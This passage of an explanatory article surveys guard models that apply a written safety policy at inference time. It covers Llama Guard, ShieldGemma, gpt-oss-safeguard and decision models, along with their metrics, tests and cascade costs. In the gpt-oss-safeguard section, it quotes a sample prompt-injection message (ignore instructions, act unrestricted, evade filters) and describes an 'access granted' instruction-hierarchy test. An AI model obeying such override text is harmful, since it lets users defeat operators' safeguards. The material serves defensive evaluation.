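# Guard models that read a written safety policy at inference time

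## What a policy-reading guard is

A guard model is a machine-learning model that checks content against a set of rules and returns a verdict. The content may be a message to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, an AI agent's use of a software tool, or a forum post. Companies also train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a guard adds an extra layer of protection. Because the guard is separate from the system it protects, an operator can replace, tighten or loosen it without changing that system.

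Early guards learned a fixed set of rules in training. Since about 2023, developers have also built guards that receive a written policy (the rules, definitions and exceptions to apply) along with the content each time they make a decision. An operator can then change the rules by editing the text. This only works if the guard applies the text it receives, and a guard can score well for a long time without doing so.

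### Where a guard sits

An input guard checks a user's message before it reaches the model, and an output guard checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. The two checks can give different verdicts on the same exchange. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question breaks no rule, but the answer counts as criminal planning. When the guarded system is an agent, the guard also checks the agent's tool calls and their results. On a platform, there may be no model to guard, and the guard checks people's posts instead.

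The simplest verdict is a label, safe or unsafe. Other guards return a score between 0 and 1, which leaves the operator to choose the threshold, or a list of the rules that the content breaks. Some also write out their reasoning, called a rationale, before or with the verdict. The surrounding software usually acts on the verdict by blocking the message, hiding the post or passing it to a human reviewer. Operators can also chain guards. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm, which a slower guard then reviews.

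### Two designs

A fixed filter is a classifier that learns its rules in training and receives no policy when it makes a decision. The standard example is OpenAI's moderation classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built it. The researchers wrote a taxonomy with short definitions of sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment, and divided some of these categories by severity. Annotators labelled examples according to detailed instructions, and the model learned from the labels to predict eight categories. The taxonomy drew careful distinctions, such as not counting hate speech as undesired when someone quotes it in order to comment on it. The model was not given any of this wording. OpenAI later wrote that it "never actually sees the safety policy", and instead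 it infers a boundary from what the flagged examples have in common.

That inference can produce results no policy writer intended. Earlier versions of the classifier marked the bare phrase "black women" as hateful, with high confidence, because of associations in the training data. Markov and colleagues fixed this by adding 69,000 synthetic examples that put people and random objects into the same insulting templates. The owner of a fixed filter can correct it or change its rules only through training examples. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, point out that relabelling old data after a change in the guidelines is often impractical, so the training set can end up mixing labels from several versions of the rules.

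A policy-reading guard takes the policy as an input each time it decides. A fixed filter computes *g*(*x*), where *x* is the content. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) writes content moderation as *f*ₚ(*x*), where the target policy *p* determines what counts as harmful but is not an input to the classifier. A policy-reading guard computes *f*(*P*, *x*), where *P* is a list of rules *r*₁ to *r*ₖ. In the version that *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses for its benchmark, the output is the set of rules that the conversation violates, and an empty set means that it complies. Changing *P* does not change the model's weights, so the same guard can serve a video-game forum with a policy on posts about cheating and a shopping site with a policy on fake reviews.

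Fixed filters are still attractive because they are fast and cheap to run and can be very accurate on the rules they were trained on. Their main expense is collecting the training examples.

The notation *f*(*P*, *x*) shows that a guard takes a policy as input, but the guard may make little use of it. If its verdict on *x* is the same whatever *P* contains, it is a fixed filter. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes close to this when a tester simply adds a policy to its input. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, in which the model kept its own fixed taxonomy. Most guards probably fall between ignoring the policy and relying on it entirely. Language models already have a safety prior, which is a learned sense of what is harmful, and the verdict can draw on both the prior and the policy in proportions that nobody can see from outside.

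### One action, two policies

Suppose an agent asks a data system to keep some public analytics records for 90 days. The operator's policy allows retention for up to 90 days, so the request complies. If the operator then lowers the limit to 30 days, the same request violates the policy.

*Jev-Guard* (2026), a paper on auditing agent actions against editable policies, records this case. The model under test correctly judged the request compliant under the 90-day policy, but wrongly gave the same verdict under the 30-day policy. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it does show that an operator who had only used the 90-day policy would have had no reason to suspect the failure.

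A rule's wording can matter in less obvious ways than a changed number. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent's failed tool call, which breaks a rule against *attempting* the operation but not one against *completing* it.

Two conditions follow for telling a guard that reads its policy from one that filters by habit:

- The verdict changes when a change in the policy's meaning changes the right answer. With *x* held fixed, if the correct verdicts under *P* and *P*′ differ, then *f*(*P*, *x*) and *f*(*P*′, *x*) must differ in the same way.
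- The verdict stays the same when only the wording, the order or the labels of the rules change.

A guard has to meet both conditions, because a system can meet either one without following the policy. A fixed filter keeps its verdict when the rules are reordered because it doesn't read them. A guard that any change to its input can throw off will sometimes change its verdict after a real edit, by luck. If renumbering turns rule 3 into rule 7, a guard that reports rule numbers must now report 7, even though the rule itself is the same.

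Researchers check the conditions with simple interventions. In a counterfactual policy test, they keep the content fixed and edit the policy so that the correct verdict changes. In an order test, they shuffle the rules and check whether the verdict stays the same. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) run a counterfactual test by deleting only the rule that the content violates, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. Keeping the other rules matters because a guard that defaults to "safe" whenever its policy is missing would pass a test that deleted every rule.

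### How testers score a guard, and what the scores miss

Published results mostly use four measures. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 forum posts, 20 break the rules. A guard flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of violations that the guard flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.
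- Exact match is the share of cases in which the guard names every violated rule and no other. If a post breaks rules 2 and 5 and the guard reports only rule 2, its yes-or-no verdict is right and its exact match is zero. Should the guard name the full set for 9 of the 20 violating posts, exact match on those posts is 45%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be 98.5% for this guard and 98% for a guard that never flagged anything. Real traffic is even more skewed. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so a filter that never flagged self-harm would be right about it 99.96% of the time. Exact match has a similar weakness when most cases are compliant, because an empty answer on a compliant post usually counts as a match. The imaginary guard would score 97.9% on exact match over all 1,000 posts.

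Precision alone can be just as misleading. Feng and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, a benchmark of 543 conversations with user-defined policies, 267 of which violate the policy. Its precision was 100% and its recall 2.25%, which means it flagged six conversations, all correctly, and missed the other 261 violations. Its F1 was 4.4%. DynaBench includes rules such as a ban on emojis, which no taxonomy of harms would cover.

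A better metric still cannot show whether a guard uses the policy it is given if every test uses the same policy. Say an operator's policy bans threats, slurs and encouragement of self-harm, and two guards each reach an F1 of 0.95 on it. One applies the text, and the other applies a general sense of what is harmful that happens to agree with the text in nearly every case. With the policy fixed at some *P*₀, *f*(*P*₀, *x*) is a function of *x* alone, so no number of further test posts can reveal whether the guard depends on *P*. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) compare a detector that combines the rule with the case and one that merely recognises that a case sounds like a violation, and write that "conventional accuracy cannot separate the two". ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools, also treats policy-steerable models as harder to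 evaluate than fixed-taxonomy classifiers.

Testing a guard on many policies does not necessarily show that it reads them, either. On DynaBench, Sadhu and colleagues tried a model that only counts the words in the conversation and never sees the policy. It scored 0.982 on AUROC, the chance that a random violation gets a higher score than a random compliant case, where 0.5 is guesswork. The model had been trained on other parts of the same test set. When they trained it on the benchmark's separate training data instead, it did little better than chance. The high score therefore reflects a flaw in how the test set was put together, and a guard's high score on such a set is weak evidence that it has read the policy.

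Their remedy is to pair each of two rules with each of two situations. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below a certain balance, with different limits for retail and institutional customers. The account holds $2,500.

| Policy | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | compliant | violation |

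A fixed filter gives the same answer for a column under every policy, so it gets two of the four cells right. A guard that reads the policy but ignores the account also gets two right. To get all four right, a guard must find the type of account, find the limit for that type, and compare the numbers.

### From moderation classifiers to policies in the prompt

The first automated moderation tools matched keywords and known files, and small changes to the text defeated them. Learned classifiers followed, and by 2022 OpenAI was offering outside developers the one described by Markov and colleagues. The step towards reading a policy came in August 2023, when OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) proposed having the company's general-purpose language model apply a platform's rules directly. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 reads the guideline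 and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then review the disagreements, ask the model for its reasons, look for ambiguous definitions and rewrite the guideline, repeating the process until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

The procedure treats a disagreement mainly as a sign that the policy is unclear. The disagreement could equally come from the model's own tendencies, and agreement on a small set of examples cannot rule those out. OpenAI listed biases from training among the limitations and wanted humans to keep checking the results. It suggested fine-tuning a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels to handle large volumes. If the smaller model learns only from those labels, it is again a fixed filter, trained on labels from GPT-4 instead of human annotators.

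In December 2023, Meta's Llama Guard put a taxonomy in the prompt of a dedicated guard model, and Google's ShieldGemma followed in 2024. Zhang and colleagues still class both families as fixed-taxonomy guards, because their training ties them to predefined risks, and name ShieldLM as an early guard that accepts a user's own rules. In 2025, Palla and colleagues at Spotify named the general approach policy-as-prompt. The policy text itself goes into the model's input, so no one has to turn it into a labelled dataset first. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that reason about a developer's policy before deciding. Such guards were too slow for live chat, because a model that generates text can take seconds per check. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, October 2026) introduced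 a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads the operator's policy and returns scores for several categories in a single pass, which is fast enough for chat.

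## Verdicts from a policy in the prompt, without written reasoning

A guard that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning can only apply the policy internally, as it processes the input. PolicyLM works this way, but the approach dates back to 2023. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both take rules in the prompt and give their verdict in the first token (a word or piece of a word) they produce.

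### Llama Guard and its list of categories

Inan and colleagues made Llama Guard by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's general-purpose language model. They had about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses and trained on three quarters of them. Each input to the guard has four parts:

1. An instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's.
2. A numbered list of harm categories, each with a plain description of what is and isn't acceptable.
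3. The conversation.
4. The output format.

The guard's output starts with "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, so software can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. After an "unsafe" verdict, a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for criminal planning. Language models generate text from left to right, so the verdict is already fixed when the guard lists the categories.

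An operator changes the policy by editing the list of categories in the prompt. A hunting shop could delete the category for guns and illegal weapons, and a film forum could add one for spoilers. To get a separate score for each category, the operator sends the content once per category, with only that category in the prompt.

Inan and colleagues prepared the model for such edits by altering the training examples. In some examples, they removed categories the content did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category the content violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise that O3 means criminal planning.

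This teaches the model which categories are active, but does little to teach it to use their descriptions. Each category had the same description throughout training, so a model could get every example right by linking category names, such as "Criminal Planning", to certain kinds of content.

The altered labels can conflict with the policy text. In Meta's taxonomy, the criminal planning category applies only when no other category does. Suppose the operator deletes the weapons category and a user asks how to buy a gun illegally. On a literal reading, the request now counts as criminal planning, because no other category covers it. The training procedure would label it "safe", because the annotators had filed it under the deleted category.

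To test the guard on another company's rules, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation test set, which has 1,680 texts labelled under OpenAI's taxonomy. They measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The zero-shot prompt contained OpenAI's categories, and the few-shot prompt added two to four examples per category, including safe texts that look unsafe.

| System, on OpenAI's test set | AUPRC |
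|---|---|
| OpenAI's own classifier | 0.856 |
| Llama Guard, no adaptation | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, zero-shot | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard, few-shot | 0.872 |

Supplying the new categories raised the score by only 0.010. Llama Guard was already close to OpenAI's classifier before it was given any of OpenAI's policy, either because the two taxonomies mostly agree or because the model applies a general notion of harm. The few-shot prompt added another 0.025, which put Llama Guard ahead of the classifier OpenAI had trained for this taxonomy. This suggests that a few borderline examples may help an operator more than a list of category names.

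These figures only measure how well the guard judged whether a text was unsafe. Its scores were lower when it also had to pick the right category. Inan and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the taxonomies. Llama Guard has one category for violence and hate, while OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence. This explanation suggests that the guard doesn't simply apply whatever definitions it receives. If it did, the way its training taxonomy groups harms would matter much less.

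Further training was an effective way to adapt Llama Guard. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations labelled for toxicity, it scored 0.626 with the new taxonomy in its prompt, against 0.945 for prompts in Meta's own test set. When the researchers fine-tuned it on 20% of ToxicChat's training data, it did about as well as a plain Llama 2 fine-tuned on all of it. Training on one taxonomy had reduced the data needed to learn the next, but the operator still needed some labelled examples.

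These results are now three years old, and Meta has since released larger versions. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 on six benchmarks of unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Its average F1 was 42.2%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model a third of its size, reached 58.5% with a shared safety instruction. DynaGuard-4B, a guard that accepts custom policies, reached 76.5% when given a set of candidate policies. Jiang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 in its native format, so its score mostly shows how poorly a taxonomy made for chat covers the actions of agents. The score does not measure how well the model handles a custom category.

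### ShieldGemma and the yes-or-no question

*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three Google guard models with a narrower task. They have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and are built on the company's open Gemma 2 models. The prompt instructs the model to act as a policy expert and includes the message and a single guideline, such as a ban on content that promotes hate based on race or religion. The model must then say whether the message violates the guideline, starting its answer with "Yes" or "No".

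The policy's wording depends on whose text is under review. A user's message may not contain or ask for hateful content, while a chatbot's answer may not contain it. The prompt also asks for a step-by-step explanation after the verdict, but Zeng and colleagues advise operators to use only the score of the first token, which the later explanation cannot affect.

The score comes from two logits, the raw numbers that a language model assigns to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The calculation ignores every token except "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a logit of 2.1 and "No" has 0.6, the probability of a violation is

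exp(2.1) ÷ (exp(2.1) + exp(0.6)) = 8.17 ÷ (8.17 + 1.82) ≈ 0.82.

Only the gap between the logits matters, so 5.1 and 3.6 would give the same result.

Zeng and colleagues' full formula has two more settings, *T* and α. The temperature, *T*, divides the log-likelihoods of the two tokens. With *T* = 2, the gap of 1.5 shrinks to 0.75 and the score falls to 0.68. α is added to both the "Yes" and "No" terms, which also pulls scores towards 0.5. In their own tests, they used *T* = 1 and α = 0, which gives the simple version above.

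The operator picks a threshold to turn the score into an action. A message that scores 0.82 counts as a violation at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8 but not at 0.9. A threshold *t* requires a logit gap of at least ln(*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)), which is 0 for a threshold of 0.5, about 1.39 for 0.8 and about 2.20 for 0.9.

In a made-up example of eight messages, the four violations score 0.95, 0.82, 0.62 and 0.35, and the four compliant messages score 0.74, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05.

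| Threshold | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 100% |

Zeng and colleagues warn that ShieldGemma can be too strict and recommend adjusting the threshold for each use. A higher threshold makes the guard more lenient, but it can't add an exception to the policy. The compliant message at 0.74 might be a news report that quotes a threat, and the violation at 0.62 might be a veiled threat. Any threshold low enough to catch the veiled threat also flags the news report. The scores would have to change to separate the two, and in a policy-reading guard, rewording the policy should be what changes them.

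Asking about one guideline at a time keeps each question simple, but a policy with six guidelines requires six calls for every message. Zeng and colleagues use the highest score as the overall verdict, so a false alarm on any one guideline can flag a compliant message.

### Decision models: many questions in one pass

In the autumn of 2026, several companies released models that answer many such questions at once. *Decision model benchmark* (Bennett, 2026) defines a decision model as one that answers a question by giving a probability to every answer on a preset list, without writing any text. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives the example of a customer who complains about a double charge. The company needs to know which team should handle the complaint, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund. A few fixed options are enough to answer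 each question.

Skipping the written explanation saves a lot of time because a language model normally runs once for every token it writes. After the model has read the input, a 200-token explanation takes about 200 more steps, while a score takes none.

Musubi, the company behind PolicyLM, also offers a smaller version with 1 billion parameters. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B* explains that the software builds one string from a short statement of the task, the operator's categories with a rule or two each, and the content to check, and puts a marker before each category. The model processes the whole string together, and a scoring layer turns its internal state at each marker into a probability for that category. The string must fit into 2,048 tokens, so a long policy leaves less room for the content.

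The model comes with a threshold of 0.46 for its built-in Nvidia taxonomy and 0.115 for custom policies, because scores under custom policies are compressed towards the bottom of the scale. A score of 0.3 therefore counts as a violation of a custom policy but not of the built-in taxonomy. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model would miss many violations of a custom policy. An operator who changes the policy may also have to reset the threshold, which requires newly labelled examples.

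Ponak and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the 1.7-billion-parameter PolicyLM in their announcement, but independent measurements exist for Jev, the model that started the trend. TypeSafe, a San Francisco company, released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, and Bennett counted about ten similar products within a few weeks.

A developer can send Jev several questions about the same data in one request, and the model evaluates them independently and in parallel. One type of question returns the probability that a statement is true, such as "this action breaks rule 4". According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe trains the model to be calibrated, so that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Calibration is useful for setting thresholds, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the policy. For example, on a forum where 2% of posts break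 the rules, a model that gives every post a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the posts that break the rules from the rest.

Feng and colleagues compared Jev with AdaGuard, their own guard. They had Jev output a probability for each rule and counted a rule as violated at 0.5 or above. They tested on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, their own set of 1,000 cases, half of which contain a violation. Most AdaptiveSafety cases are records of agents at work, and their policies have 1 to 100 rules.

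| Model | AdaptiveSafety: F1 | AdaptiveSafety: exact match | DynaBench: F1 | DynaBench: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 83.4% | 57.6% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.7% | 52.7% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 88.7% | 77.1% | 76.1% | 70.7% |

Jev did about as well as GPT-5.2, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI that wrote an analysis before each verdict. A model can therefore reach these scores without written reasoning, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what reasoning adds. AdaGuard led on AdaptiveSafety but fell behind both models on DynaBench. Its lead is less surprising because Feng and colleagues had trained it on other examples from the AdaptiveSafety dataset.

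Jev was much better at detecting violations than at identifying which rules were broken. On AdaptiveSafety, only 40% of the rules it flagged had actually been violated. Its exact-match score was 57.6%, but that includes the 383 compliant cases in which it correctly flagged nothing. It named exactly the right rules in 193 of the 500 violating cases, or 39%, compared with 57% for AdaGuard-8B by the same calculation.

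Long policies make this kind of error more likely. If a model checks 50 rules independently and wrongly flags each 1% of the time, it will flag at least one rule in about 39% of compliant cases. Jev's mistakes are probably not independent, but it flagged 117 of the 500 compliant cases in AdaptiveSafety, compared with 14 of 276 in DynaBench. A threshold above 0.5 would have removed some false alarms but missed more real violations.

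The scores also pool all the cases. AdaptiveSafety includes pairs with the same agent behaviour but different policies, and an overall F1 does not show how often Jev's verdict changed with the policy.

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) tested six decision models on a different task, finding errors in 100 records of an agent that handles apartment rentals. Three models, from Perplexity, Liquid and OpenAI, could reach Saha's target of at least 80% precision and 80% recall, both at the same threshold, but Jev could not at any threshold. The sample was small and came from one business, and the task involved no safety policy, so the result is better evidence of the need to test a model on one's own data than of how well Jev works as a guard.

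Saha also illustrates why the default threshold of 0.5 can mislead. If a model gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every success 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.50 catches no failures. The remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measure the results on the rest.

Bennett compared eight decision models on tasks such as spotting made-up claims and choosing tools for an agent. The leading models had similar accuracy but differed in how sensitive they were to the wording of the question. This sensitivity matters as much as accuracy for a guard, because rewording a rule without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. Vendors have begun to advertise that their models do respond to changes in meaning. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduces a model that accepts requests in Jev's format and calls it the most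 "policy-steerable" of its size.

### What a custom category changes

Suppose an operator adds a category called "Harassment" and defines it as contacting someone again after they have asked you to stop, so a single insult does not count. A guard that follows the definition will let the insult through, but one that relies on what it learned in training about the name will flag it, and will probably miss a polite fifth message to someone who has asked the sender to stop.

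The test of Llama Guard on OpenAI's taxonomy cannot distinguish a guard that reads the full policy from one that looks only at the category names. OpenAI's categories are all familiar harms under familiar names, so a guard that looked only at the names would get most of the benefit of the new prompt.

Zeng and colleagues ran ShieldGemma on the same test set with OpenAI's definitions in the prompt, partly because their own taxonomy has no separate category for self-harm. The 9-billion-parameter model scored an AUPRC of 0.907, well above the 0.856 of OpenAI's classifier. This shows that a guard can do well with definitions it was not trained on.

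The result is weaker evidence that the guard used those definitions. Self-harm was not really new to ShieldGemma, whose category for dangerous content includes instructions for suicide. The researchers also took the highest score across all the categories, so the model got full credit for a post about self-harm even if only the question about violence produced a high score. They did not run a comparison with Google's own definitions, which would have shown how much the change of wording contributed.

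Models sometimes confuse one category with another. When Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same kind of single-guideline prompt, it also marked 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment. Some of those examples may have been both. But a model that judged whether text was harmful in general, rather than whether it was harassment, would produce the same pattern. An operator who had banned only harassment would then see hate speech blocked and think that the category worked.

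A clearer test would use a definition that contradicts the category's name. The operator could define "Violence" as revealing the end of a film and submit a spoiler and a threat. A guard that follows the definition flags the spoiler and passes the threat, and one that follows the name does the reverse. The operator could also keep the usual definition of violence but rename the category "Category X". If the guard then misses threats that it caught before, it was relying on the name. In the tests of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on OpenAI's data, the name and the definition always agreed.

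According to its documentation, PolicyLM-1B "decides mostly from the content itself" and does not read every clause closely. Baseten tells operators to write compact policies with the decisive clause first, and not to expect the verdict to change when they edit a single rule. The warning applies to a model of this size, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version may do better. PolicyLM-1B still counts as a policy-reading guard, but operators should use it to choose broad categories and not rely on it to enforce an exception.

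The developer of *Railz*, an even smaller guard, has measured something close to this. The 0.6-billion-parameter model receives a list of prohibited categories and outputs the name of the violated one, without any reasoning. The developer reports a 75% success rate on a counterfactual policy test using pairs of cases. A fixed filter could not change its verdict on any pair, so Railz clearly makes some use of the policy. But its policies are lists of categories, so the test probably measures whether its verdict changes when a category is added or removed. That is easier than responding to a change within a definition, and Railz still failed a quarter of the time.

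## Guards that reason through the policy before the verdict

A guard can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can build on earlier ones. In the bank example, such a guard can write down the account's type and limit before it compares the numbers. A single-pass guard like PolicyLM-1B has to do all of this internally, which may be part of why it doesn't reliably follow edits to a single clause.

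### One call to gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card, the larger model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them per token, and fits on a single H100, a common data-centre chip. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token, so it responds faster.

The operator puts the policy in the system message, which normally holds a chatbot's instructions, and the content in the user message. Groq, a company that hosts the model, gives a complete example in its guide, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. The example policy bans prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. It defines three terms, lists what violates the policy and what is safe, and gives four short examples with their correct answers. It also requires the answer in JSON, a structured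 format that software can read. The content to check is a message telling the model to ignore its instructions, act as an unrestricted character, and explain how to get around content filters.

The model first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then the final answer. In Groq's example, the answer has three fields: a 1 for a violation, the category "Direct Override", and a one-sentence rationale. The name "Direct Override" isn't in the policy's list of violations. It comes from the first worked example, which, like the message being judged, is a command to ignore all previous instructions. The guard could therefore have reached this verdict by matching the message to that example, without using the definitions.

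The call produces two explanations, a chain of thought and a rationale in the JSON. The chain of thought comes before the verdict and can influence it. The rationale comes after the violation field, so it can only justify a verdict the model has already given. Software usually receives the chain of thought in a separate field. Triton AI, a service at the University of California, San Diego, tells developers not to display that field to users. OpenAI also intends the chain of thought only for developers and safety staff, and warns that it can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't match the supplied policy.

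Triton AI's example is a one-sentence policy that bans requests for credentials or secret keys, followed by the two permitted answers. The application still has to check the reply's format, because nothing in this setup forces the model to follow it. The operator also has to decide what happens to a message when the reply is unreadable.

The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Higher effort generally means a longer chain of thought and a longer wait. OpenAI published results for each setting only on a multilingual test of general knowledge, where the 120b model's average score rose from 78.1% at low effort to 80.9% at high effort. That test doesn't involve applying a policy, so operators have to measure whether more effort improves their guard's verdicts.

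### What training added

The method comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI built for its own products. OpenAI used reinforcement fine-tuning, in which it gave a model policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it when its judgement matched that of human experts. This training makes the kind of reasoning that led to a reward more likely. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can change its rules faster than it could retrain a classifier.

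OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of the same approach, and put no direct training pressure on its chain of thought. If the reward depends only on the label, a chain of thought that ignores the policy gets the same reward as one that applies it, as long as both reach the right label. The training tasks then determine how much the model learns to rely on the policy. If the same post appears under different policies with different correct labels, the model can't get them all right from a general sense of what is harmful. OpenAI has not described how varied its training policies were.

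OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of the two models. In the main test, which is internal, the model receives several policies at once and must classify each text under all of them. The score, multi-policy accuracy, counts a case as correct only if every label is right. Like exact match, this is stricter than scoring a yes-or-no verdict.

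OpenAI also used two public datasets, ToxicChat and the moderation set it released with the 2022 paper by Markov and colleagues. It tested the moderation set with its internal safety policies. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on some of those policies.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set: F1 | ToxicChat: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
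| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A guard that scores 46.3% may be much more accurate on individual labels. If each case came with five policies and the guard's errors were independent, it would need to get about 86% of the labels right to reach that score. OpenAI did not publish the number of policies per case or the share of cases that broke none of them, so the differences between models are more informative than the scores.

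The base models that OpenAI fine-tuned to make gpt-oss-safeguard can also reason, and they received the same policies. Fine-tuning added 13.8 points to the larger model's multi-policy accuracy and 11.5 points to the smaller one's. Size made much less difference, as the two base models were only 0.4 points apart. The fine-tuned 20b model did slightly better than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. The ability to reason and a policy in the prompt were evidently not enough to do well on this test.

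The gain may have come from training that made the models better at applying any policy, or from training that taught them how OpenAI's experts tend to interpret OpenAI's rules. An internal test can't show which explanation is right if its policies and labels come from the same company as the training data. A test with policies from elsewhere would be better evidence, and Zhang and colleagues ran one with SafePyramid.

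On the public datasets, fine-tuning added only 2.5 to 4.2 points, and on ToxicChat gpt-5-thinking did better than both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. These tests all cover familiar kinds of harm, so a model that relies mainly on its safety prior can do well on them. Judging a text against each of several policies separately is harder, because a clearly unpleasant text may still violate only one of them.

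OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and OpenAI suggests that training one may be worth the extra work for complex risks. One reason could be that the labels contain information the policy leaves out, such as how experts settle borderline cases. The model may also fail to use everything in the policy. Second, reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything a large platform receives.

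The models are also worse than their base models at following the instruction hierarchy, which gives system messages priority over user messages. This weakness matters because the content under review can contain instructions. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tries to make the model say "access granted" when the system message forbids it. The 20b guard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its base model. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so the rate may differ when the model is classifying content.

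### Paying for the reasoning

Li and colleagues measured how much written reasoning slows a small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B. The standard version averaged 0.24 seconds per case, and the version that writes out its thinking averaged 8.4 seconds on the same hardware. Users may not have to wait for all of that extra time, because a check on their message can run while the main model is working on its answer, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains. A check on the answer may have to hold the text back until the guard has finished.

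OpenAI's main solution is a cascade, in which a model that needs little compute checks everything and passes a small part of it to one that needs more. In its checks for biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall pass content to Safety Reasoner, the slower guard. OpenAI still used this design in 2026. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the documentation for GPT-5.6 describes a fast classifier that checks every conversation for content about biology or cyberattacks, followed by a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

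In some cases, OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets the answer immediately and the review finishes later. OpenAI can still intervene if the guard finds something unsafe. This works well against someone who needs many answers to do harm, but not when a single answer is dangerous and the user has already read it.

Even with these measures, the reasoning can take a lot of computing power. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. The company often starts with a strict policy and ample computing power, then adjusts the policy as it learns more about the actual risks. In August 2026, it introduced a separate system to monitor its riskiest internal work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this system adds about 20% to the computing power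 needed for the work it covers.

### A cascade in numbers

Suppose a platform receives a million messages a day, and 1,000 of them break its policy. The first stage is a small classifier that uses 1 unit of compute per message. It catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant messages. The second stage is a reasoning guard that uses 100 units per message. Of the messages it receives, it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the compliant ones.

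The first stage passes on 950 violations and 49,950 compliant messages. The reasoning guard therefore checks 50,900 messages instead of a million, and catches 855 violations. The recall of the cascade is the product of the two stages:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

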